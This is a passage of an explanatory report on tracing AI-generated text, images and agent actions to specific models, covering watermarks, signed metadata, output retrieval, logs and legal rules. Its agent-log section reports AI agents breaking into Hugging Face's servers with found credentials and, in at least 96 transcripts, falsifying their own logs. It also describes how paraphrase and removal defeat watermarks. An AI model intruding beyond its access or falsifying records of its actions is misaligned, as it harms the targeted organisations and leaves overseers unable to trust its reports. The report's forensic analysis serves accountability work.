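These thresholds assume a normal distribution, and the exact thresholds would be somewhat higher. Identifying one of ten labs takes slightly more surviving text than detecting a single watermark, but identifying one user among millions takes far more.

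Testing billions of keys is also slow, so longer identities are usually encoded as a string of bits. A 32-bit message can distinguish 4.3 billion sources. Most schemes assign each token to one bit, so a 400-token text has only 12 or 13 tokens for each of the 32 bits. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a scheme in which every token carries some evidence about every bit. This improved on earlier methods, but the message was still fragile.

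Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven methods on texts of 250–350 tokens, with settings that kept the effect on quality small. After synonyms had replaced 10% of the words, the best method recovered 71% of the message's bits, where guessing would recover 50%. After a paraphrase by GPT-5 mini, it recovered 51%. One wrong bit points to a different source, so recovering most of them isn't enough. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all 32 bits right at 71% accuracy is about 1 in 66,000. In the tests, no method could recover complete messages, even after the 10% edit.

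Another problem is that many decoders return a string of bits even when the text is unmarked. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore argue that a method should first establish that a message exists. Their method calculates a separate confidence level for each bit. Paraphrase also defeats other multi-bit methods. In *PURA* (2026), two earlier methods with 30-bit messages almost never recovered the correct message after paraphrase. The paper's own method kept substantially more of the bits.

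A smaller set of identities could still distinguish versions of a model. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, gave each copy of a model a signature by adding a different random vector to its internal activations as it generated text. They ran the text back through the model and trained a classifier to recognise the signature. With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score was 99.1%, but scores fell as they added more copies. The signature survived paraphrase better than a green-list mark when the task was to separate marked text from human text, but the researchers didn't show that it could still identify the right copy after paraphrase. Their method requires access to the model's internal activations.

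### Marks in images

Developers can mark an image at three stages:

| Location of the mark | How it gets there | How someone reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Software adds a faint pattern to the finished picture | A matching detector looks for the pattern |
| Decoder | The developer alters the decoder so that every picture it produces carries a code | A trained network recovers the code |
| Starting noise | The software uses a key to choose the noise from which generation begins | Software works backwards from the picture to estimate that noise |

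Someone who runs an open model can usually skip a separate marking step, but putting the mark in the decoder makes it harder to avoid. In *WOUAF*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2023) gave each user of Stable Diffusion a slightly different decoder by scaling its weights according to a 32-bit code. A network recovered 99% of the bits from unedited images, and accuracy was about the same with 16- or 64-bit codes. With 128-bit codes, it was 94–97%, depending on which layers carried the code.

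Suppose an investigator accepts a match when at least 30 of the 32 bits agree. If bit errors are independent, this rule would recognise 99.6% of a user's images, while an unmarked image would match that user's code once in 8 million tests. But if the investigator compared the unmarked image with the codes of a million users, the chance of at least one match would be about 12%. A match is therefore much weaker evidence when it comes from searching a large database than when the investigator already has one suspect.

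**Cropping** an image to a quarter of its area would halve the score of an evenly spread mark, as long as the detector could find the correct alignment. The score of a mark in the starting noise could fall further, because cropping also makes the original noise harder to recover.

Compression damages a watermark less if developers put the mark in coarser patterns or train the detector on compressed images. Kim and colleagues included simulated edits in training, and their method did 11% better on average than earlier ones across several kinds of image processing.

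**Regeneration** is more serious because a second model rebuilds the detail that contained the watermark. This can happen when nobody means to hide the source, for example when a designer asks model B to redraw model A's picture. If model B also adds watermarks, the final image may carry only model B's.

SynthID is now the most widely shared image watermark. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as recoverable after cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise says that watermarks can withstand screenshots better than metadata, but it gives no detection rates. Without detection rates, nobody can calculate how much a missing SynthID mark should count against OpenAI's involvement.

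### Who marks text and images now

The marking duty in the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, has moved text watermarks from research into everyday products. By early December, the main arrangements were:

| Provider | Text | Images | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models listed as supported, worldwide | Signed metadata on supported files | Eligible organisations for text, anyone for files |
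| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in a phased rollout; optional for API customers worldwide | SynthID and signed metadata | Approved researchers and expert organisations for text, anyone for images |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | Anyone with an accepted login for images |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The text mark works through sampling, and on six older models it may be missing if a user changes the sampling settings. The text detector is available only to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude outputs.

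OpenAI has been more cautious about text than about images. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo reports that OpenAI withheld the text detector from the public because of missed watermarks and false positives. Its public checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but finds only OpenAI's signals.

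In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector for images, video and audio to the public. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector also recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, and will later recognise Apple's. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The detector can highlight the marked parts of a picture, which would help with the earlier example of a photograph in which a model replaced a car with a tree.

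No equivalent exists for text. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a law firm's briefing, notes that only the provider with the secret key can run its test and that nobody can independently confirm the result. An investigator choosing between Claude, GPT and Gemini would need three companies to cooperate. A negative result from Anthropic wouldn't make a human author much more likely if GPT or Gemini could have written the text.

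More providers may start watermarking their text. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that Meta and Microsoft have also agreed to the EU rules. In December 2026, Mistral published a text watermark and detector. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 900.

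### What a found mark proves

A mark found in a text is evidence that a marked model chose some of the surviving words, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the whole text or had any of the ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote every sentence of the original. A light proofread may leave no detectable mark, since nearly all the words are still the writer's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's mark even if Claude only cleaned it up or translated it.

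Watermarks have one advantage over passive fingerprints when several models have worked on a text. In the earlier likelihood calculation, model B's words counted against model A, so the evidence for the two could cancel out. With watermarks, model B's words are neutral under model A's key, and model A's words are neutral under model B's, so a detector can find both marks in the same document.

Suppose both models in the bus-route briefing use the green-list mark with separate keys. The final text has 1,000 words, or about 1,330 tokens, and a fully marked text of that length would score 21. As before, 56% of the words come from model A and 20% from model B. If the edits are scattered, a model A token and the token before it both survive 31% of the time, so model A scores about 6.6. Model B edited last, so its words still have their original context, and it scores 20% of 21, or 4.2, just above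 the threshold.

The scores would identify both models, but not what role each played or how much of the text each wrote. Model A's score of 6.6 could mean that 31% of its marks survive at a green rate of 50%, or that 63% survive at a green rate of 37.5%. The lower green rate might occur in factual writing, which allows fewer choices of words. One of textGrain's developers told 樊 that its mark can't measure the human and AI shares of a text either.

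### False marks and removal

False positives can have causes other than random matches. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a person who quotes Claude's text may carry its mark into their own work. A model trained on marked outputs can inherit a detectable trace. People may also forge marks, and a study for the European Commission (2026) includes resistance to forgery in its definition of a reliable method.

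As with forged fingerprints, even rare cases like these can outnumber random matches. If one in 1,000 texts from other sources carries the mark because of quotation or forgery, the likelihood ratio at a threshold of 4 falls from nearly 30,000 to below 1,000. An investigator should therefore check which passage contains the mark and whether it is a quotation before concluding that the writer used the model.

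People can also remove watermarks on purpose, but current methods for images leave detectable traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested six removal methods and trained a detector for each. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detectors recognised at least 99% of the processed images. In a separate test of five methods, only one of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the detector. However, the researchers also proved that, under idealised assumptions, removal could produce images indistinguishable from clean ones.

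These detectors were trained on examples of the removal methods they were meant to recognise, so they may miss unfamiliar ones. If only one image in 10,000 had gone through a removal process, a flagged image would have a 1% chance of being one of them. Even a correct detection would not identify the model, because the trace comes from the removal process. It would show only that the missing watermark doesn't rule out a provider that normally adds one.

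## Records that identify the model without examining its output

Someone may still have a record of where a work came from after editing has removed its watermark and blurred the model's style. This provenance record can identify the model even if the text no longer resembles the model's writing. The identification depends on whether the record is still linked to the disputed work and whether the person or organization keeping it is honest.

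| Record | Who holds it | What it links | What an edit does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Anyone who has the file | A file's exact contents to the company that signed them | Supporting software adds a signed step, other software breaks or drops the record |
| Stored outputs | The model's provider | A text to an earlier output | The record stays intact, but the match gets weaker |
| Edit history | The author or the maker of the writing tool | Each change to a time and an account | The history gains an entry |
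| Agent log | The company running the agent, and the services it contacts | An action to an account, key or run | Changing an entry requires access to the log |

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Products usually call the result Content Credentials. When model A generates a picture, the service attaches a manifest, a small package of data, in three steps:

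1. It writes statements about the file, such as that a generative model made it, and which product did so.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel value changes.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key. A certificate links that key to the company.

Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature without the company's help, which isn't possible with most text watermarks. If both are correct, the picture is exactly the one the company signed. How precisely the manifest identifies the model depends on what the company wrote in it. A product name identifies the lab but may not specify the model's version.

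An edited file no longer matches its original hash, so C2PA records edits as further steps. Suppose a designer opens model A's street scene in a program that supports C2PA and has model B enlarge it. The program keeps the earlier manifest and adds a new one, which lists the original picture as an "ingredient", describes the enlargement and includes a new signed hash. The manifests in the finished file list both models in the right order, while methods that examine pixels would probably detect only model B.

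The chain breaks at the first program that doesn't support the standard. That program may delete the manifest or leave it in place with a hash that no longer matches. A mismatch alone is poor evidence, since it could mean that someone brightened model A's picture or attached its manifest to an unrelated one. Many platforms also strip metadata from uploads, and a screenshot is a new file without the original's metadata. Some services keep a copy of the manifest and use a watermark in the picture to find that copy.

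Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence about the source. Suppose only 10% of model A's pictures still have their credentials when they reach an investigator. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for model A over a source that never adds them, which hardly changes the odds.

A valid signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true or complete. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a printed AI picture.

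### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Text loses its metadata as soon as somebody copies it out of the file, but the provider may still have the original. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that providers store every output and search for near matches, a method called retrieval. The provider compares the disputed text with each stored output and keeps the best result:

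score = highest similarity between the disputed text and any stored output

An exact copy scores 1. The provider reports a match if the score passes a threshold, which it sets low enough to catch paraphrases but high enough to exclude most unrelated texts.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways, with embeddings that represent meaning and with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 did better even on heavily reworded and reordered answers, probably because paraphrases keep names and technical terms. It detected 98% of these paraphrases of GPT-2 XL's answers at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 56% for a green-list watermark.

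That database held only 3,000 texts. When the number of stored outputs rose from one million to 15 million, the share of paraphrased passages that retrieval found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. Retrieval found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it used only their first 20 words, and its performance began to level off at about 50 words.

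*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes a harder test in which five rounds of paraphrasing caused a 75% drop in the accuracy of retrieval. It is unclear whether the paraphrased texts kept their original meaning.

All these results concern AI detection. Krishna and colleagues set the 1% false positive rate using human texts, so it doesn't show how often one provider's database would match another provider's output. That rate could be higher, because models that receive the same question often make the same points. A paraphrase of model B's answer might match an answer that model A gave to somebody else. To identify the model, an investigator would want both providers to search their databases and would then compare their best matches.

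Storage is a smaller problem than false matches. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT's outputs in 2023 would fill 5 terabytes a month, about the capacity of a portable hard disk. But a full database would produce more false matches than one of 15 million outputs, which is less than 1% of the two billion monthly visits they assumed. If chance matches were independent, a database ten times as large would raise the false positive rate from 1% to nearly 10% at the same threshold. Raising the threshold would prevent this but miss more paraphrases.

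A teacher could reduce false matches by limiting the search to outputs from the weeks of the assignment, as the researchers suggest, or from one student's account. Searching 300 outputs instead of 15 million would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 1 in 5 million if chance matches were spread evenly. But they aren't, because a student who discussed the topic with a model and then wrote the essay alone would have the kind of stored text that produces a false match.

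A true match can also mislead about who wrote the text. If a person wrote an essay and asked a model to correct the commas, the stored output would match the essay almost perfectly. A log that includes the user's request would show that the essay came from the user. In the bus-route briefing, model A's log would contain the consultant's five points and the resulting draft, and model B's would contain the text before and after polishing, so the two logs together would show what each model contributed.

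That detail also makes the search a privacy risk. Even a service that answers only "match" or "no match" lets people test whether a text came from the provider's model, and stored outputs may contain users' private information. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users, capping the number of searches and returning only a yes or no. A yes would identify the provider, but not the version or the model's role. An investigator who needs those details must get access to the stored conversation, and ask for it before the provider deletes it.

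### Edit histories

An edit history shows how a document reached its final form. In *Who wrote this?*, Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, used one to measure his own part in an article he had written with Claude. He saved 26 versions after the rough first draft, along with his instructions and the full conversation.

The professor traced each word of the final text to whoever typed it. Claude had typed 72% of the words, the professor 26% and an outside editor 2%. He then sorted 83 substantive changes by who had caused them. People caused 87% of the changes, either by editing the text themselves or by telling Claude what to change. Claude initiated the other 11, which were corrections, checks and similar tasks.

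The finished article doesn't show either figure. Pangram estimated that 18% of it was AI content, and GPTZero classified it as a probable mixture. One article can't show how accurate either detector is, but it shows how much a judgment based on the final text can differ from the record of how the text was written.

The 87% counts changes made after Claude had written the first draft, so it doesn't measure who supplied the ideas in that draft. The professor also classified his own contribution, with Claude's help, and an independent reader might have sorted some changes differently.

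An ordinary word processor's history reveals less about the model. It could show that 1,000 words appeared in the consultant's briefing at once, but not whether she pasted them from model A, model B or an old report of her own. The professor's record identifies Claude because he kept the conversation. A writing tool with a built-in model could automatically record the model's version and the request. The tool in *Who Asked for This?* already does this for requests.

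Editing adds detail to this kind of record, but the author often controls the history and can leave out versions, retype a model's text by hand or make up a plausible history afterwards. Times recorded by the tool's maker are harder to fake than the dates on an author's own files. According to Zach, GPTZero now sells edit-history replay and advises teachers to ask for drafts when its detector flags an essay. But many honest writers keep no drafts, so a missing history is weak evidence of how a text was written.

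### Why an agent's actions need logs

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by running commands or sending requests to websites. Many of its actions leave no prose to analyse. A login or a deleted file looks the same whichever model caused it, so an investigator has to trace identifiers from the action to the account or key that authorised it, then to a particular run of an agent, and then to the model version. If 1,000 runs share a key, an investigator can't tell which of them acted from a server log that records only the key. Investigators can identify the run if each one has its own identifier, recorded with the model and user behind it.

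Whether records can identify a model can depend on whose logs are available. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company stated in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that it didn't know which model had powered the intruding agents, or even whether it was a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

Four days later, Hugging Face compared its records with OpenAI's and learned which lab the agents came from. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three matches. First, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Second, the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Third, both companies had found the same account on that outside service. Matching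 credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because the agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too.

Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from another outside server. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's summary of about 17,600 actions, which the company reconstructed from those logs and compared with its own. The summary describes the intruder as a single agent, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used OpenAI's internal records and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

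METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an improvised message board. It concluded that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Those percentages can't be used to determine which model took a particular action. OpenAI's records show that one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and another read ten protected rows of a dataset. Someone who relied on the percentages alone would attribute every action, including these two, to the research model.

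The names that agents gave themselves did not reliably identify them. One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, and later learned that it was an agent's name. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but only 429 of about 63,000 messages had signatures. A signature could show that the same key holder sent two messages, but not which model the key holder was. Once the investigators had a nearly complete set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it.

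The server's login records would have been less useful. Until early July, OpenAI let many research runs share one login to the server where the message board later appeared, so a record of that login couldn't show which agent had used it.

The transcripts had faults too. They gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified some entries to show one command when a different one had run. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Hugging Face's logs provide a partial check because they record what reached its servers, regardless of what the transcripts show.

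### Missing logs and interested record-keepers

If the intruder had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have had a log to compare. Hugging Face might have traced a rented server to a customer, but it would have had to identify the model some other way. Provider logs are also missing for texts and images that people make with open models they run privately.

Hosted models' logs can still help when they contain no match, by making those models less likely sources. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a text came from hosted model A, 30% from hosted model B and 20% from an open model. The providers of A and B search their logs, and each search would find 95% of the texts its provider's model produced. If neither finds a match, the probability of an open model rises to 83%, and that of model A falls to 10%.

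This works only if the investigator can trust the providers. Model A's provider may be facing a liability claim, which gives it a reason to report no match. If there is a 30% chance that the provider would report no match even if model A wrote the text, such a report lowers the probability that model A wrote it only to 41%.

OpenAI was in a similar position after the break-in. It supplied the transcripts, chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR stated that, except where noted, no redaction had affected its conclusions. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later provided a much broader set. To test whether that set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible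 for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

**Independent access** makes checks like this possible. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Access has limits, though. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the research model, and delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating.

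**Retention duties** would stop a company from deleting its logs before a dispute begins, but they would also reduce users' privacy. Storing only hashes of outputs would reveal less about users. An investigator could then confirm an exact copy but not a paraphrase, because changing one word produces an unrelated hash.

**Signed logs** make later changes visible. Each entry gets a code that also depends on the entry before it:

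code for entry n = hash of (entry n and the code for entry n − 1)

Changing entry 500 would change its code and the code of every later entry. Software that the agent can't control has to write and sign the entries, or the agent could falsify them before they are signed, as some agents did in OpenAI's transcripts. The company could still rebuild the whole chain, because it holds the signing key. If it deposits the latest code with an outside party every hour, it can't rewrite anything older than the last deposit without being caught. It could still leave a run out of the log from the start, and an outsider might discover the omission only from the records of a service the agent had contacted.

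## What laws and courts ask of attribution

Watermarks, signed metadata and logs can identify a model only if a company inserts or keeps them, and laws in the EU, China and California now require some of this. The EU's rules mainly require companies to disclose the use of AI. China's rules also require the provider's identity, and California's also require the version of the system. Liability law, professional duties and the evidence a court will accept, rather than these rules, determine who must pay or face punishment when AI content does harm.

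### What providers must mark in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. Providers must mark the system's text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and make available a way to detect the mark. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some published text. These duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, which now applies to those systems too.

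The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidelines, marking concerns a work's artificial origin, "not … who created the content". Providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose and don't have to keep a full history of the content. A detector need only report whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. If it reads a single company's marks, a positive result also points to that company, but this is a by-product of how companies have built their detectors.

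Content that mixes human and AI material still needs a mark. There are exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the original or its meaning. The guidelines give examples of both:

| No mark required | Mark required |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and spelling, or polishing style slightly | Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
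| Cropping slightly, sharpening or adjusting colour | Adding, removing or replacing an object so that the picture's meaning changes |
| Blurring faces | Combining pictures in a way that misrepresents people or events |

In the bus-route briefing, the provider of model A must mark the draft. Model B's polishing may be exempt, depending on how far it changed the consultant's style or meaning. If it is exempt, a missing mark from model B is weak evidence that model B wasn't involved, even if its provider obeys the law. Companies can also mark more than the law requires. For example, Claude's watermark appears in its translations, which the guidelines exempt.

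The marking duty in Article 50 doesn't cover source code or those actions of an AI agent that people aren't meant to perceive directly, such as a request to a website. It would therefore not have helped Hugging Face identify the agents that broke into its servers.

### Standards without error rates

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. Providers that sign agree to put both signed metadata and a watermark in image, audio, video and document files. Text outside a file can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. The code encourages providers to name the company and the AI system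 in the metadata, and they may also include the model's version.

The code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false positive rate. It calls for providers to demonstrate "low error rates" on varied material, which may but need not include other companies' AI output. A provider could therefore follow the code without measuring how often its detector responds to a competitor's text, which an investigator needs to know to decide between two models.

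The code is also sceptical of passive fingerprints. It considers methods that work without a mark too immature to meet the legal requirements, and allows them only as an optional extra. For an investigator, other parts of the code are more useful:

- **Signed results.** A user can ask for a signed copy of a detection result, with a timestamp and a hash of the content tested. This makes it harder to dispute later which version of a document somebody checked.
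- **Old marks.** A company that retires a detector must replace it with one that can still read its earlier marks. If it stops offering detection altogether, it must give the detector to the authorities.
- **Shared access.** By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to check content against several companies' watermarks. One option is a public signal in the content that shows which detector to use. Such a signal would often reveal the provider before anyone ran the detector.

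A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Published text and human review

Deployers must label AI-generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control, and a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should know the subject and at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling.

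This duty doesn't apply if the consultant sends her briefing privately to a client, because she hasn't published it. If a town council used AI to prepare the same briefing and put it on its website, the council would have to either label the briefing or properly review it and take responsibility for it, no matter which model it used.

However, the exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Suppose the council's editor approves the briefing and a colleague then asks model B to polish it. Correcting commas would leave the exception intact, but rewriting the argument would require either another review or a label. An edit history could show what changed after the approval without identifying model B.

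The duty covers professional use, so it doesn't require a student to label an essay. Schools and universities set their own rules for that.

### Provider and version in China and California

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of output and hidden labels in file metadata. California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026. The table compares what the hidden information must contain.

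| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI origin | Required | Required | Required |
| Provider | Encouraged by the code | Name or code required | Name required |
| System and version | System name encouraged, model version optional | Not required | Both required |
| Identifier for the individual output | Not required | Required | Required |
| Edited content | Exempts standard editing and minor changes | No exemption based on the share of human editing | Names the system that created or altered the content |

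California's law comes closest to requiring model attribution, but only for images, video and audio. An identifier for each output could be even more useful than the model version, because it could lead an investigator to a specific entry in the provider's records. That works only if the metadata survives and the provider still has the entry.

China's measures also require online platforms to check uploaded files for hidden labels and sort content by the strength of the evidence. Content with a hidden label counts as AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform finds other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being generated. These grades concern AI detection, since a trace that justifies suspicion needn't identify any model.

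A user in China can ask a provider for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if it makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must keep a log of the request for at least six months. So when a picture circulates without a label, the provider may still have a record of the request that produced it.

From January 2027, California's 2025 amendment also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data in files and forbids them from knowingly removing it. This should reduce the removal of signed metadata, which is one of its main weaknesses. Neither China's measures nor California's act sets a numerical accuracy requirement for marks or detectors.

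### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The information in a digital file isn't a product, so the directive applies to a defective AI system but not to a bad essay itself. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Someone who only lost money because a briefing contained a wrong figure would need a different legal basis for a claim.

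The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways. First, once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs. Second, the court must presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence ordered. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows they are likely.

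These presumptions concern what was wrong with a product and what the defect caused, but they don't establish whose product it was. Suppose a patient is injured after following dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. If she used a named app, she can sue the company behind it without knowing which model it runs on. She needs to identify the model only if she also wants to sue its developer, as the maker of a defective component. The court's power to order disclosure could help her identify it, because the company will normally know which model it used.

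If she found the advice on an anonymous website, the presumptions won't help her identify whom to sue. Comparing the text with several models' writing might suggest a developer, but she would still have to connect the text to a defective product. Under the directive, if no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor can become liable unless it names the manufacturer or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

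When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. If both model A and model B were defective and contributed to the harm, she wouldn't have to show which model produced which part of the text. The companies could argue about their shares of the liability afterwards.

### What a court requires of an expert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges often use the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Mikros lists five: whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control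 its use, and its acceptance among specialists.

Courts set no maximum error rate. For model attribution, the harder requirement is that the method fit the case. For example, ATLAS's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 74.3% when both the subject and the model versions were new. An expert who quoted the first figure in a dispute about a new version would be citing a real result from the wrong conditions. A detector's low false positive rate on human texts is also irrelevant to whether Claude or Kimi K3 wrote a passage.

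Researchers have tested asking a frontier model to name the source and have published the method's error rates, but there are no agreed standards for which model to ask, what prompt to use or how many attempts to make. The provider may also withdraw the model before the other side can repeat the test. A trained classifier with fixed weights is easier to reproduce, although it needs validation on the relevant models and kinds of editing.

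Mikros doubts that AI detection would meet these standards, partly because detectors have wrongly flagged many texts by non-native English writers. The best detectors now wrongly flag far fewer texts overall, which weakens this objection to AI detection. The objection remains important for attribution, where few studies report error rates for different groups of writers.

A party might try to avoid this scrutiny by submitting a detector's printout without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would require such machine-generated evidence to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025, and public comments closed in February 2026. Under the normal timetable for rule changes, it couldn't take effect before December 2027. For now, judges have to use the existing rules on relevance, authentication and expert evidence.

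European forensic guidance concentrates on how an expert reports the result. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, an association of forensic laboratories, recommends that experts report a likelihood ratio for two competing explanations and leave the probability that either is true to the court. The network's 2015 guideline also gives an example of a scale for putting the ratio into words. Some of the ratios from earlier sections would fall on it as follows:

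| Likelihood ratio | Wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Supports neither explanation | A frontier model names Claude when the alternative is Kimi K3 (1.12) |
| 2–10 | Weak support | A classifier names one of eight models after full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues (9) |
| 10–100 | Moderate support | The same classifier names a model from an unedited answer (31) |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong support | Mistral's detector finds its watermark, at the rates Mistral reports (over 900) |
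| 1,000–10,000 | Strong support | ATLAS names a family under familiar conditions (over 1,000) |

The guideline helps model attribution mainly by requiring an expert to state the alternative explanation. A report that compares Claude with Kimi K3 has to address the possibility that Kimi K3's text may show the same features, which a statement like "The text shows features of Claude" could hide. The scale's wording can still mislead anyone who ignores the base rate.

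### How detectors have figured in rulings

Published rulings deal much more with whether somebody used AI than with which model they used. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a federal court in Massachusetts reviewed a high school's punishment of a student for using AI in a history project. The plagiarism service Turnitin had flagged the work. The teacher also examined the revision history, which showed large pasted passages and about 52 minutes of work, while classmates had typically spent seven to nine hours. Some of the cited books didn't exist. The judge refused to order the school to change the grade or lift the punishment while the case continued, and found that the school had reasonably concluded that the student had cheated.

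The detector's result was one part of that evidence. The revision history and the invented books would have been suspicious without it, and they didn't depend on a software company's claims about accuracy. The school didn't need to identify the language model, because it was punishing the student for presenting AI text as his own.

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California housing dispute, the judge ended the case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as genuine testimony. The misconduct was submitting false evidence, so it didn't matter which program had made the video.

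Many other rules make a person or organisation responsible for what they use. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited fake cases from ChatGPT. The lawyers had admitted using ChatGPT, but the penalty would have made as much sense if they had used another model, because lawyers are responsible for the documents they sign. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it didn't need to know who had built the underlying model.

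### Claims that depend on the model

Identifying the model becomes decisive when the claim is against its developer, and even the version can matter. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty argued in the English High Court that Stable Diffusion infringed its trade marks by producing pictures with imitations of Getty's and iStock's visible watermarks. The judge found limited infringement by some early versions but rejected the claim for two later ones, because there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced such marks with them. Getty could link its examples to versions because it knew how people had generated them. If it had only found the pictures online, it would have needed metadata or a forensic method precise enough to distinguish versions.

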